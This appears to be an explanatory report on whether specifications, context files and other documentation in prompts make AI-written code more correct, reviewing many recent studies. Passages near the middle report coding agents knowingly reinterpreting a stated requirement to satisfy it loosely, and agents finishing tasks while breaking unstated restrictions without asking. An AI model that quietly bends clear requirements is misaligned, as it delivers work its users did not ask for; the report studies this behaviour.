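# Does documentation in the prompt make AI-written code more reliable?

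## What does it mean to steer a code generator with documentation?

A code generator is a language model that writes program code from a request in ordinary language. In this report, steering it with documentation means giving it any natural-language text beyond the bare request, such as detailed requirements, pages from a library's manual, a file of project rules, or a guide to one kind of task. Programmers supply this text to get code that works and fits the project. The practice has spread fast since 2025 with the rise of coding agents, in which a language model repeatedly reads files, runs commands and edits code until it judges the task done.

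### How added text acts on a model

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text the model is given at that moment, including its own unfinished answer. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traces all the information a model can use to one of these two sources. The weights probably contain information about a function from a popular library, since thousands of public programs use it, but a rule that one company adopted last week must be in the context for the model to use it.

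Adding text leaves the weights as they were. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what it changes instead. Current language models consist of stacked blocks. In each block an attention layer blends information from the surrounding tokens into the token at hand, and a small neural network with fixed weights W then processes the result. The researchers proved that a block's output with a text Y in the context equals its output without Y, provided one adds a certain correction ΔW to the weights:

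output(W, context with Y) = output(W + ΔW, context without Y)

This correction is a mathematical equivalence that no computer actually carries out, and ΔW differs from token to token. But it gives a fair picture of what a manual in the prompt does. The model computes as if it had been slightly retrained, until the manual leaves the context. If Y doesn't change the attention layer's output, ΔW is zero.

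Documentation in the prompt influences a model's output but does not guarantee that the model will follow it. A line such as "never edit generated files" changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, as do the request, the code already in the context and the patterns learned in training. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) states, "An instruction file is not binding." No part of the agent checks whether the model followed the rules. Anthropic's manual page *How Claude remembers your project* likewise describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration". For users who need a guarantee, it recommends permission settings and hooks, which can block an action regardless of what the model generates.

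### The agent loop, and where each text enters it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works through a request:

1. The agent assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing a folder or running a command.
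3. If the model asked for a tool, the agent runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message with no further tool call.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, follows much the same loop. When told to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. In both products, the model decides when to stop.

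Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discounts to an invoicing program. The **task specification** is the text that describes what the program must do in this task, including constraints and edge cases, such as applying the discount before tax and never letting an invoice total go below zero. It usually comes with the request.

By then the agent has already loaded the **context file**, a text file that it reads at the start of each session. The file is kept in the repository (the project's folder of code and its history) under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex looks for these files before doing any work. It joins them from the project's top folder down to the current one, and by default stops adding files at a combined 32 KiB. A file in a subfolder overrides a more general one only by coming later in the prompt, so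 even the order of precedence depends on the model following it. In Bolin's account, these standing instructions carry the same priority label as the user's messages and come before the request.

A **skill** is a packaged written guide to one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how skills are loaded into the context in stages. At startup, the context holds only each skill's name and description. If the model judges a skill relevant, it reads the full guide and may then open other files the guide mentions. A skill for generating invoices would therefore add only its name and description in any session where the model didn't judge it relevant.

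The developer can paste **library documentation** into the request, or the agent can find it through a web search or in the project's files. If the agent finds it, the documentation arrives partway through the loop as tool output. A **security rule**, such as one requiring every public endpoint to validate its input, can go in the request, the context file or a separate file. Claude Code can load a separate file at launch, or only when the agent reads a file that matches a given pattern.

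All these texts share the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one call. Anthropic puts the limit for its flagship models at a million tokens. Long sessions still fill the window, because every file the agent reads and every command output stays in it. The agent then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may not survive. Partly for this reason, Anthropic recommends in its manual that users write lasting rules into a context file.

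### Context files in practice

The format needs no special syntax. Its website, AGENTS.md, calls it a README for agents and suggests sections on the project, its build and test commands, code style, testing and security. An invented example for the invoicing program:

```
# AGENTS.md

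## Setup and tests
- Install dependencies with `pnpm install`.
- After any change in `services/billing/`, run `make test-billing`.

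## Conventions
- Store money as whole cents, never as decimal amounts.
- Do not edit `src/generated/`. A script overwrites it.

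## Security
- Build database queries with parameters, never by joining strings.
```

Because the file has a fixed name, Sharma could count its uses by searching the public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. On November 27, 2026, the search found about 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, roughly 70 times as many as in August 2025. It excluded copied and archived repositories. Large projects often contain many of these files, but about 719,000 were in a repository's top folder, so at least that many projects use the format. There were another 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. Of the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 52 had an instruction file for some agent.

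The general count includes many small personal projects. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) took a census in October 2026 of 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars each, and found a context file in the top folder of 26.3%. Half of these projects had written more than 818 words, and a tenth more than 3,010. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and pointers to other files. The most common subjects for rules were code conventions (74.4% of projects), building and delivery (72.6%), and the agent's way of working (67.3%). About half the projects told the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. The projects gave no reason for 74.0% of their instructions.

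Language models sorted the statements in this census, and the topic figures are rough because a human reviewer agreed with the models on a statement's subject area only 43–50% of the time, against 82–83% on whether it was a rule or a description. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a different method and sample, also found that practical matters were the most common. Of the 2,303 context files it examined, 75.9% contained testing instructions and 70.8% contained implementation details, but only 14.8% covered security. The files vary widely in length and structure. One has 21 lines, and another has 329 lines in 74 sections.

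Some of this text doesn't come from a person who knows the project. A third of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census showed signs of a generator, a tool, text shared with other projects, or an AI's help. In 44 repositories, the development server of Next.js, a web framework, had added library documentation to the context file, in the form of a warning that the framework's functions may differ from what the model learned in training.

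### Measuring correctness and measuring obedience

In most experiments on documentation, researchers judge code by running it. A test is a program that gives the code an input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, an invoice of 2,000 cents with a 10% discount should come to 1,800. Hidden tests are tests the model does not see, which the researchers run after it has written the code. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the code passes all the hidden tests. A rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of five percentage points.

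Adherence is the share of cases in which an agent follows a written instruction, out of all the cases where that instruction applies. Researchers measure it by inspecting the code or the agent's actions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) turned instructions from real context files into scripts that check whether a commit, a saved set of changes, satisfies them. They found that agents followed the files more often than not, though they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

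The two measures can disagree in either direction. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) illustrate one direction with a request for a Fibonacci function that must use a loop. A function that calls itself instead returns the right numbers and passes every test, but breaks the instruction. They scored 31 models separately on tests and on instructions, adding five requirements of style and structure to each task. Even the best model met all five in fewer than half the tasks.

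Conversely, a model that closely follows the text in its prompt can write wrong code when that text is wrong, as *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found in an experiment on repairing faulty programs. Five models received either a correct diagnosis of the fault, an incorrect one, or no diagnosis beyond their own reflection. All did worst with the incorrect diagnosis, because they acted on it. When asked separately whether that diagnosis was correct, they mostly recognised that it was not.

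### When text can raise the pass rate

A document can rescue a task only if the code would otherwise fail because the model lacks something the document contains. The rule about whole cents doesn't help an agent that would have seen the convention in the neighbouring code anyway. The model must also take in the text and follow it, and following it must be enough to make the code pass. This last condition is far from guaranteed. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) points out that a model can understand what a program should do and still fail to construct the algorithm. Tasks that the document spoils, perhaps by distracting the model or prompting a needless change, count against those it rescues.

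Simple accounting puts these together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers:

gain = g × a × r − h

Here g is the share of all tasks that fail because the model lacks information the document contains, a is the share of those tasks where the model follows the document, and r is the share of tasks that pass when the model does follow it. The last term, h, is the share of all tasks that pass without the document but fail with it. The gain is the change in the pass rate.

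Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks fail for lack of the information (g = 10%). The model follows the document in 90 of them (a = 90%), and 45 of those pass (r = 50%). The document also causes 20 other tasks to fail (h = 2%). The net gain is 25 tasks, or 2.5 percentage points, even though the model follows the document in 90% of the tasks that need it.

Perfect adherence would raise the gain only to 3 points. Doubling g, by writing down things the model more often lacks, would raise it to 7. If g fell below about 4.4%, with the other numbers unchanged, the document would lose more passes than it gained. The formula omits some ways a text can help, such as nudging the model toward a different familiar solution without supplying any missing fact. It does explain why average pass rates fell by about 6% of their original level when Zhong and colleagues added five style requirements. Those requirements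 supplied nothing the tests called for, so g was close to zero and h was nearly all that remained.

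## Does spelling out the requirements make the code more correct?

Added text is most likely to help when it states requirements the model could not have known, such as whether a company applies discounts before tax. Experiments from 2026 found large gains from supplying such requirements, though the gains depended heavily on which ones the prompt included.

### What happens when a description leaves something out

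Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked people to build a function that suggests meeting times. It takes the day's calendar events and a desired duration, and returns a list of possible start times, or an empty list if there are none. Suggestions should respect "typical working hours" and avoid existing events. Times arrive as text such as "09:30". The description sounds complete, but it leaves a good deal open:

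- when working hours begin and end, and whether a meeting may run past the end
- whether suggested start times are a minute, a quarter of an hour or an hour apart
- whether a meeting may start at the moment another one finishes
- how to treat existing events that overlap each other or begin before working hours
- the order of the returned list
- what to do with a duration of zero, or a time that isn't a valid time

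The program will do something in each of these cases, whether or not anybody thought about it. If the model sets the working day as nine to five but the user meant eight to six, the code runs without an error and returns the wrong list.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AM-Bench* that agents usually don't stop to ask when a request is vague or incomplete. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or reporting on access logs, and wrote versions of each with some information vague or missing. Five models ran every version in four different harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the request stated the restrictions, such as which data the agent must not open, agents respected them in 98.7% of runs. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the request, agents still finished the job 77.5% of the time, about as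 often as before, but every finished run broke a restriction that the full version would have stated. The researchers had deliberately included tools that made it possible to break the restrictions. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked a question in only about one in ten of the runs with incomplete information.

### An experiment with three levels of detail

Onagh and Nayebi tested whether people could close such gaps by writing more down. Their 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering, which involves working out what software must do. Half worked on the meeting task, and the other half wrote a function that checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups of 24, balanced for experience with Python and language models. Everyone received the same description, used the free version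 of ChatGPT-4o, and had to write at least five tests of their own.

One group could start prompting immediately. Another first filled in a light template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last group filled in a fuller template, where they also had to specify invariants (properties that must hold in every valid run), negative requirements (things the program must never do), edge cases and tie-breaking rules. An invariant for the meeting task might be that no suggested slot overlaps an existing event.

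The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Without a template, programs failed 21.54 of them on average. The light template brought this down to 19.67, a cut of 8.7%, and the fuller template to 11.38, a cut of 47.2%. The researchers had labelled each test with the kind of mistake it was meant to catch:

| Share of tests failed | No template | Light template | Fuller template |
|---|---|---|---|
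| Omitted constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Violated invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge cases | 48.1% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The fuller template helped most with rules that apply to the whole program, but code written with it still failed half of the tests for omitted constraints. Only one of the 24 programs passed all 33 tests, and no program from the other two groups did.

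Programs passed more tests when the specification contained functional requirements, invariants or negative requirements, and fewer when it contained acceptance criteria. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler possible explanation is that these differences reflect which template was used, rather than the effect of individual headings. Acceptance criteria have a heading in the light template but not in the published fuller one, while invariants and negative requirements appear only in the fuller one.

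Participants next had to add a requirement. In the meeting task, no meeting could start after 15:00 on a Friday, although the original description never gave the function a date. Adding the requirement broke things that used to work in two programs from the group without a template, two from the light-template group and four from the fuller-template group. The researchers describe the damage under the fuller template as shallower. Their averages work out at about one newly failed test per affected program with the fuller template, four or five with the light one, and one with no template. Eight affected programs are weak evidence about whether detailed specifications make later changes safer.

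Participants also estimated how many hidden tests their code would pass. Those without a template overestimated by 22.8 percentage points, those with the light template were off by 5.7 points, and those with the fuller template underestimated by 22.2 points. People using the fuller template were therefore about as far off as those with no template, though Onagh and Nayebi present the results as better calibration. Underestimating may well be the safer error, since someone who doubts the code is more likely to check it.

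The study also used only one AI model, which is now old, and two small tasks. The hidden tests covered rules the researchers had stated and others they considered plausible, so a participant who carefully specified one working day could fail because the tests assumed another. The raw difference between the groups is clear (p < 0.001). After adjustment for other factors, the fuller template still roughly halved the expected failures, but that result was no longer statistically significant once corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

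The fuller template made people consider edge cases before they wrote any prompts, and they might have asked for better code even if they had then discarded the template. Their prompts included only 60% of what they had specified. Onagh and Nayebi therefore attribute the effect to the work of specifying, including the planning, rather than to the wording alone.

### The same requirements, withheld or supplied

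To isolate the effect of the text, a study has to remove the human author. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks modelled on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The clients' opening requests left out a lot, and the researchers reconstructed the complete requirements from the conversations that followed. Two current models then built the software, once from the opening request alone and once from the complete requirements.

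When a task specification was added to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate rose from 6% to 75%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 5% to 71%. The specification must account for nearly all of the difference, since the model, the task and the hidden tests stayed the same in each comparison. This is the clearest evidence that a task specification can make code correct.

Part of this gain arises because the opening requests could omit how the tests would start the program or what format its output should take. A program with the wrong output format fails the tests even if it otherwise does the client's job. A user who judged the programs less strictly than the tests did would have seen a smaller gain. Even with the complete requirements, the two models failed 25% and 29% of the tasks.

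Not every omission does this much harm. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) compared the original and vaguer versions of tasks from three standard collections of programming problems. In MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, ambiguous or incomplete descriptions lowered the success rate of a single attempt by 36 to 44 points, depending on the model. In LiveCodeBench, which contains competition problems, the drop was under three points. LiveCodeBench descriptions include example inputs and correct outputs, which can settle what the prose leaves open. On some tasks, models have even done better with less detail.

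### A fixed page of rules for every task

Writing complete requirements for each task takes a lot of work. It takes less work to write down once what must hold in all of a team's code. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested this approach with a 267-word "specification frame" placed unchanged before every request. The frame gives the model the role of a senior engineer in a regulated finance and healthcare business and lists rules for its code. Money must be in exact decimals or whole cents, because the usual binary fractions cannot represent most decimal amounts exactly. Times must carry a time zone. A payment request that arrives twice must not charge the customer twice. Other rules cover passwords, database queries, file paths and secrets in the code. If a task is ambiguous, the model should take the strictest reading that fits.

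Dhuri wrote 50 backend tasks, such as a partial refund or a password reset, and ran each with and without the frame on five models. The requests didn't mention the rules; a refund task, for example, didn't specify decimals. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis method before the runs and kept the one answer each model gave, which ruled out rerunning disappointing cases.

Nine automatic checkers looked for one kind of defect each by analysing the structure of the code. Only those relevant to a task counted, and each could count once per program, so a program with three faulty money calculations had one money defect. The frame reduced the count for all five models:

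| Model | Defects without frame | Defects with frame | Better with frame, of pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 24 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 21 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 | 2 | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 9 of 10 |

The total number of defects fell from 148 to 23, and the reduction was statistically significant for each model. Money defects fell from 66 to 8, and cases of missing protection against repeated requests fell from 32 to 2. Defects in login and access tasks, where the models had made fewer mistakes to begin with, fell from 19 to 8.

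The frame helped most with the models that made the most mistakes without it, as one would expect if it works by supplying rules they weren't already applying. Two tasks whose own wording drew attention to time zones also support this explanation, since no model produced a defect in either, with or without the frame. But these are only two tasks, and Dhuri had not predicted the pattern across models.

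The checkers look for exactly what the frame tells the model to do, so they come closer to measuring adherence than correctness. Dhuri, who also wrote the book that introduced the frame, replies that the study is testing whether the model follows those instructions, and that a model gets no credit for repeating a rule in a comment while breaking it in the code. That's fair, but a program can use exact decimals throughout and still compute the wrong refund. Dhuri did not test whether the programs did their jobs, so the frame could have broken some of them undetected.

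Results from Bandit, an independent security scanner, somewhat reduce the concern about circularity. Bandit found 53 problems of medium or high severity without the frame and 11 with it, and every model had fewer with the frame. Dhuri also found that 16 of the 500 answers were cut off, 14 of them written with the frame, and that some checkers could find nothing in those answers as a result. Leaving out the affected pairs didn't change the conclusions.

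Dhuri also did not test a neutral text of the same length. Any 267 words about careful engineering might have made the models more careful, although that probably doesn't explain the whole effect, given which specific defects disappeared. Each model answered in a single turn, without tools, so the result may not carry over to coding agents.

### Why agreement between attempts is a poor warning sign

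If people could tell which requests were unclear, they could focus on clarifying those. One popular method is to ask the same model for several programs and compare what they do, since conflicting behaviour suggests that the request is unclear. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the answer might be 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, depending on whether the repeated numbers should be removed entirely. They found that models often produced programs with conflicting behaviour from the same ambiguous request.

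The absence of a conflict means much less. Richter and Papadakis asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a function that finds the maximum in a list mixing whole numbers, decimals and text. In every attempt, the function returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. Nothing in the attempts showed that the request could be read another way.

Semantic collapse occurs when all the sampled programs behave identically on a set of inputs. It is harmless if the shared behaviour is what the user wanted and detrimental if it isn't, but the programs alone don't show which is the case. With ten attempts per task, the three models in the study collapsed onto a wrong answer in 10–16% of the original MBPP tasks, and in 23–55% when the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Disagreement among the programs did increase on average, which is compatible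 with the finding of Yang and colleagues, but it was absent on a large share of the tasks where it was needed as a warning.

There are two reasons why agreement reassures less than it seems to. One is arithmetic. If a model would produce a different behaviour with probability ε in any one attempt, the chance that k attempts all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵏ

If an interpretation of a task comes up one time in ten, ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time. It takes about 300 attempts to rule out, with 95% confidence, any alternative with a probability above 1%. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of running that many attempts at more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

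The other reason is that, however many attempts the model makes, they all come from the same weights and the same prompt, so they reflect the same tendencies. Ten people who learned a convention from the same textbook will agree on it, but their agreement is no evidence that the client uses it. More attempts give a better picture of what the model tends to write, but information about what the user wanted has to come from somewhere else.

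This undermines an early approach to clarification. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) detected ambiguous requirements and asked the user about them before writing the final code. It decided when to ask by checking whether sampled programs gave different results. Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, using another model that knew the correct behaviour as the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks the model never asked, because its programs already gave the same wrong answer. The questions could also miss the relevant ambiguity, since they covered only the differences between the programs the model had produced. By the end of the conversations, its programs gave the same wrong answer in 48.7% of the tasks.

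### Agents that ask questions

Agents can also notice for themselves that information is missing, but in 2025 they rarely did so unprompted. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 reports of real software problems and gave them to agents that had to fix the code. Without an explicit instruction to ask questions, the agents went ahead without asking. When they were required to question a simulated user who knew the full report, every model solved more problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But when questions were optional, most models could not tell the incomplete reports from the complete ones.

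Telling models they can ask questions doesn't reliably get them to ask about what's missing, either. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems and told models to ask a question if anything was unclear, or else write the code. The problems called for about 1.6 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, though many of those were about things that weren't missing.

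How often the models asked questions depended on what was missing. Most of those tested asked about a missing unit in two thirds of the relevant cases, and about missing numerical precision every time. When rules for comparing items or breaking ties were missing, even the best model asked in only 12.5% of cases. A reader can see from the text that a unit is missing, but has to imagine two items with the same score to notice that a tie-breaking rule is missing. Onagh and Nayebi's fuller template required people to imagine that case.

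Newer models do better, at least when they are told to ask questions. In one condition, Li and colleagues told the agent to clarify critical details and let it question a simulated client for as long as it liked before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate was 49% in this condition, compared with 6% when it had only the bare request and 75% when it had the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39%, 5% and 71%. For these two models, asking questions produced between half and two thirds of the gain from complete requirements. The best of the nine models in this condition, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67%.

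Agents now ask questions in ordinary use as well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that on complex tasks Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than its users interrupt it. This finding doesn't show whether Claude Code asks about the right things.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much an agent's questions could help when different kinds of information were missing. For runs in which the agent had asked something, they replaced the result with the same system's average result when it had full information. This raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only three when restrictions were missing. This makes sense, because an agent can carry on without knowing what is forbidden but gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce. People who write specifications should therefore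 put restrictions first, as Huang and colleagues recommend, and not count on the agent to ask about them.

### Requirements that are stated and still not met

AI-written code can violate a requirement even when the prompt states it clearly. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a solution that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't. In one task, an agent had to write a function that repairs the failed fields of a record while preserving the correct ones. It first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields. Then it switched to a design that could overwrite the correct fields, and noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

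More detail in the specification would hardly have helped, since the agent had read the requirement and reinterpreted it. Asking for a review helped little. On 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 43.4% in an ordinary run and 44.2% when the researchers repeated the task description before coding and asked it to check its plan for mistakes. In another test, the researchers posed as the people who had written the task and asked the agent where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, saying they wanted advice for revising the description. After the agent listed its departures, they told it that the description would stand and that it should check each departure against the text. It then passed 49.6% of the tasks.

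## When does adding text make the code worse?

Any added text can make the model fail tasks it would otherwise have got right (the h in the accounting above). Pass rates have fallen even when the text was accurate and relevant to the task, though wrong or irrelevant text is the more obvious cause.

### Removing detail from short and long prompts

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of text from prompts to find out what each contributed. They tested ten models on two collections of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 short exercises, each with a function's name, its inputs and a brief description, averaging 231 characters in total. The 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench come with a full description, a list of constraints, the input and output format, and worked examples.

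The researchers degraded each prompt in three ways:

- **Vaguer wording.** They replaced precise words and names with broader ones, such as "arrange" for "sort".
- **A missing constraint.** They deleted one explicit requirement, such as a limit on the size of a number or a rule about order.
- **Typing errors.** They added misspellings and faulty formatting without changing the meaning.

Deleting a constraint lowered the pass rate by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Typing errors made little difference on either benchmark.

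The average changes on LiveCodeBench are small because many gains and losses offset each other. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 52 problems it had failed before and failed 64 it had passed. Akli and colleagues divide the number of gains by the number of losses, so a ratio of 1 means the two cancel out. For vaguer wording, the average ratio was 0.40 on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench. For a missing constraint, it was 0.20 and 0.89.

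The figure of 0.89 slightly understates the harm from missing constraints. It averages the gain-to-loss ratios of ten models, and StarCoder2-15B, the weakest of them on LiveCodeBench, raises the average because it had twice as many gains as losses. Across all ten models there were 294 gains and 387 losses, a ratio of 0.76. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model on these problems, fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, so a missing constraint can matter even in a detailed prompt.

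Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two collections to overlap within LiveCodeBench prompts, where a model that loses one part can often recover the information from another. Memorisation may also contribute, because HumanEval is old and public, and its exercises appear in training data. Claude Sonnet 4 still passed 96.3% when the researchers reworded the descriptions but kept the function names, and 89.0% when they changed the names as well. After the renaming, the model seems more likely to have stopped recognising familiar exercises than to have missed a requirement.

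### How an accurate detail can mislead

Some programs became correct after the researchers deleted a true statement. One problem describes cities joined by roads, with no loops in the network, and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. A traveller who had to return to the start would use every road twice. Without the return, the best trip avoids repeating the longest path between any two cities:

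shortest trip = 2 × total length of the roads − longest path

In the problem's sample network, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the full description, Claude Sonnet 4 instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted a line saying that each road's length is between 1 and 10⁹, the model found the longest path and wrote a correct program.

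The deleted line only shows a programmer how large the numbers can get and doesn't affect the formula. Akli and colleagues think that this bound and a warning about overflow (numbers too large for the space reserved for them) steered the model toward the largest road length.

Ordinary vocabulary may have a similar effect. In another problem, someone can exchange each country's currency for the next country's and wants as much of the last currency as possible. The model handled the exchanges in reverse order, so money gained in an early exchange wasn't available for later ones. When the researchers changed "currency" to "resource" and "countries" to "entities", the model handled the exchanges in order and got the right answer. They suggest that the financial wording had triggered a habit of tracing conversions backwards.

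They sorted two sets of such improvements by hand: 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a constraint was removed, and 52 that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, solved only with vaguer wording.

| Change to the prompt | Why the original version failed, in the researchers' judgement | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint deleted | It prompted code that read the input in the wrong format | 21 (39%) |
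| | It suggested a familiar but wrong algorithm | 19 (35%) |
| | It prompted an optimisation that contained a bug | 9 (17%) |
| | It matched a memorised but wrong solution | 1 (2%) |
| | No identifiable cause | 4 (7%) |
| Wording made vaguer | Variable names called up a memorised wrong solution | 14 (27%) |
| | Subject terms such as "boxes" led to an unsuitable shortcut | 14 (27%) |
| | Incidental bugs, which went away when a new function name prompted a rewrite | 7 (13%) |
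| | Wording about the method led to an unsuitable template | 5 (10%) |
| | The description of the input led to faulty reading code | 5 (10%) |
| | The wording of a constraint left a boundary unclear | 4 (8%) |
| | Chance, or no clear cause | 3 (6%) |

In the largest group for Claude Sonnet 4, the algorithm was correct and only the code that read the input was wrong. A developer who ran the program would probably notice that quickly. A wrong algorithm that works on simple inputs is much harder to catch.

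### How much of this is chance?

The explanations in the table are the researchers' interpretations of pairs of programs, and a program can change for reasons unrelated to the deleted words. The study used temperature 0, at which the model should always pick the most likely token and so produce the same output each time, but in practice it may not. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice at that setting with identical prompts, and the outcome changed on 6 of 70 tasks, or about 9%. Vaguer wording changed the outcome for Claude Sonnet 4 on 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The models and tasks differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but a good share of those changes might have happened without the vaguer wording.

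Meaningless text can also change answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four knowledge and reasoning tests. They sampled 20 answers per question with the words and 20 without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test, but some questions became easier and others harder, by more than sampling noise would explain. The questions that changed for one model were almost unrelated to those that changed for another. These were not coding tasks, but they show that an edit can improve results even if the old wording wasn't misleading.

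Akli and colleagues try to rule out chance by looking for problems on which two or more of the ten models improved. They found 69 such problems with vaguer wording and 27 with a missing constraint. These counts are close to what chance would produce. If each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, two or more models would have improved on about 58 problems with vaguer wording and about 31 with a missing constraint.

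The researchers describe their study as generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. It gives good evidence that detailed prompts can still work when a detail is removed, but much weaker evidence that particular words mislead models. It does not offer a way to tell in advance which true statement to leave out.

### Adding a formal specification

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger and more consistent loss when it tested ten models on 1,006 competition problems. Each problem has a plain-language description and a formal specification, which states in logical notation what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The specifications are written for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The models wrote Rust code from the description, the specification, or both, and hidden tests checked the code.

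| Pass rate for six of the ten models | Description | Specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.6% | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 66.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 43.9% | 51.6% |

Adding a specification to the plain-language description hurt all ten models. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 95.43% to 80.62%, far more than the two or three points of uncertainty in either figure. Every model still did better with both than with the specification alone, though the difference was only 0.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

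Experts reviewed the specifications, and the researchers corrected 132 of them, partly by checking whether a specification would accept wrong outputs. For a model that already had the description, a specification mostly repeated what the program had to do, so adding it could fix few failed tasks, and it made the model fail many that it would otherwise have solved.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause. Models have seen many programming problems in plain language with solutions, but far fewer formal specifications paired with code. The researchers say their results are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it, for instance by training a model on more of these specification-code pairs and checking whether the loss in performance shrank.

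The error analysis shows that models often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program itself, where they cause syntax errors. Other programs were too slow. A specification might state a condition for every pair of items in a list, and a model that turns this directly into loops will compare every pair. For a list of 100,000 items, that takes about five billion comparisons. With both texts in the prompt, 42 of Claude Opus 4.7's programs ran out of time.

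Unfamiliar syntax can't explain the whole loss for that model. It failed 46 problems with the description alone and 195 with the description and the specification. About 85 of those 195 programs ran but gave a wrong answer, which is more than all its failures without the specification. The loss may also be limited to formal notation. In the freelance tasks of Li and colleagues, plain-language requirements that supplied missing information raised pass rates by more than 60 points.

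### Does length alone do harm?

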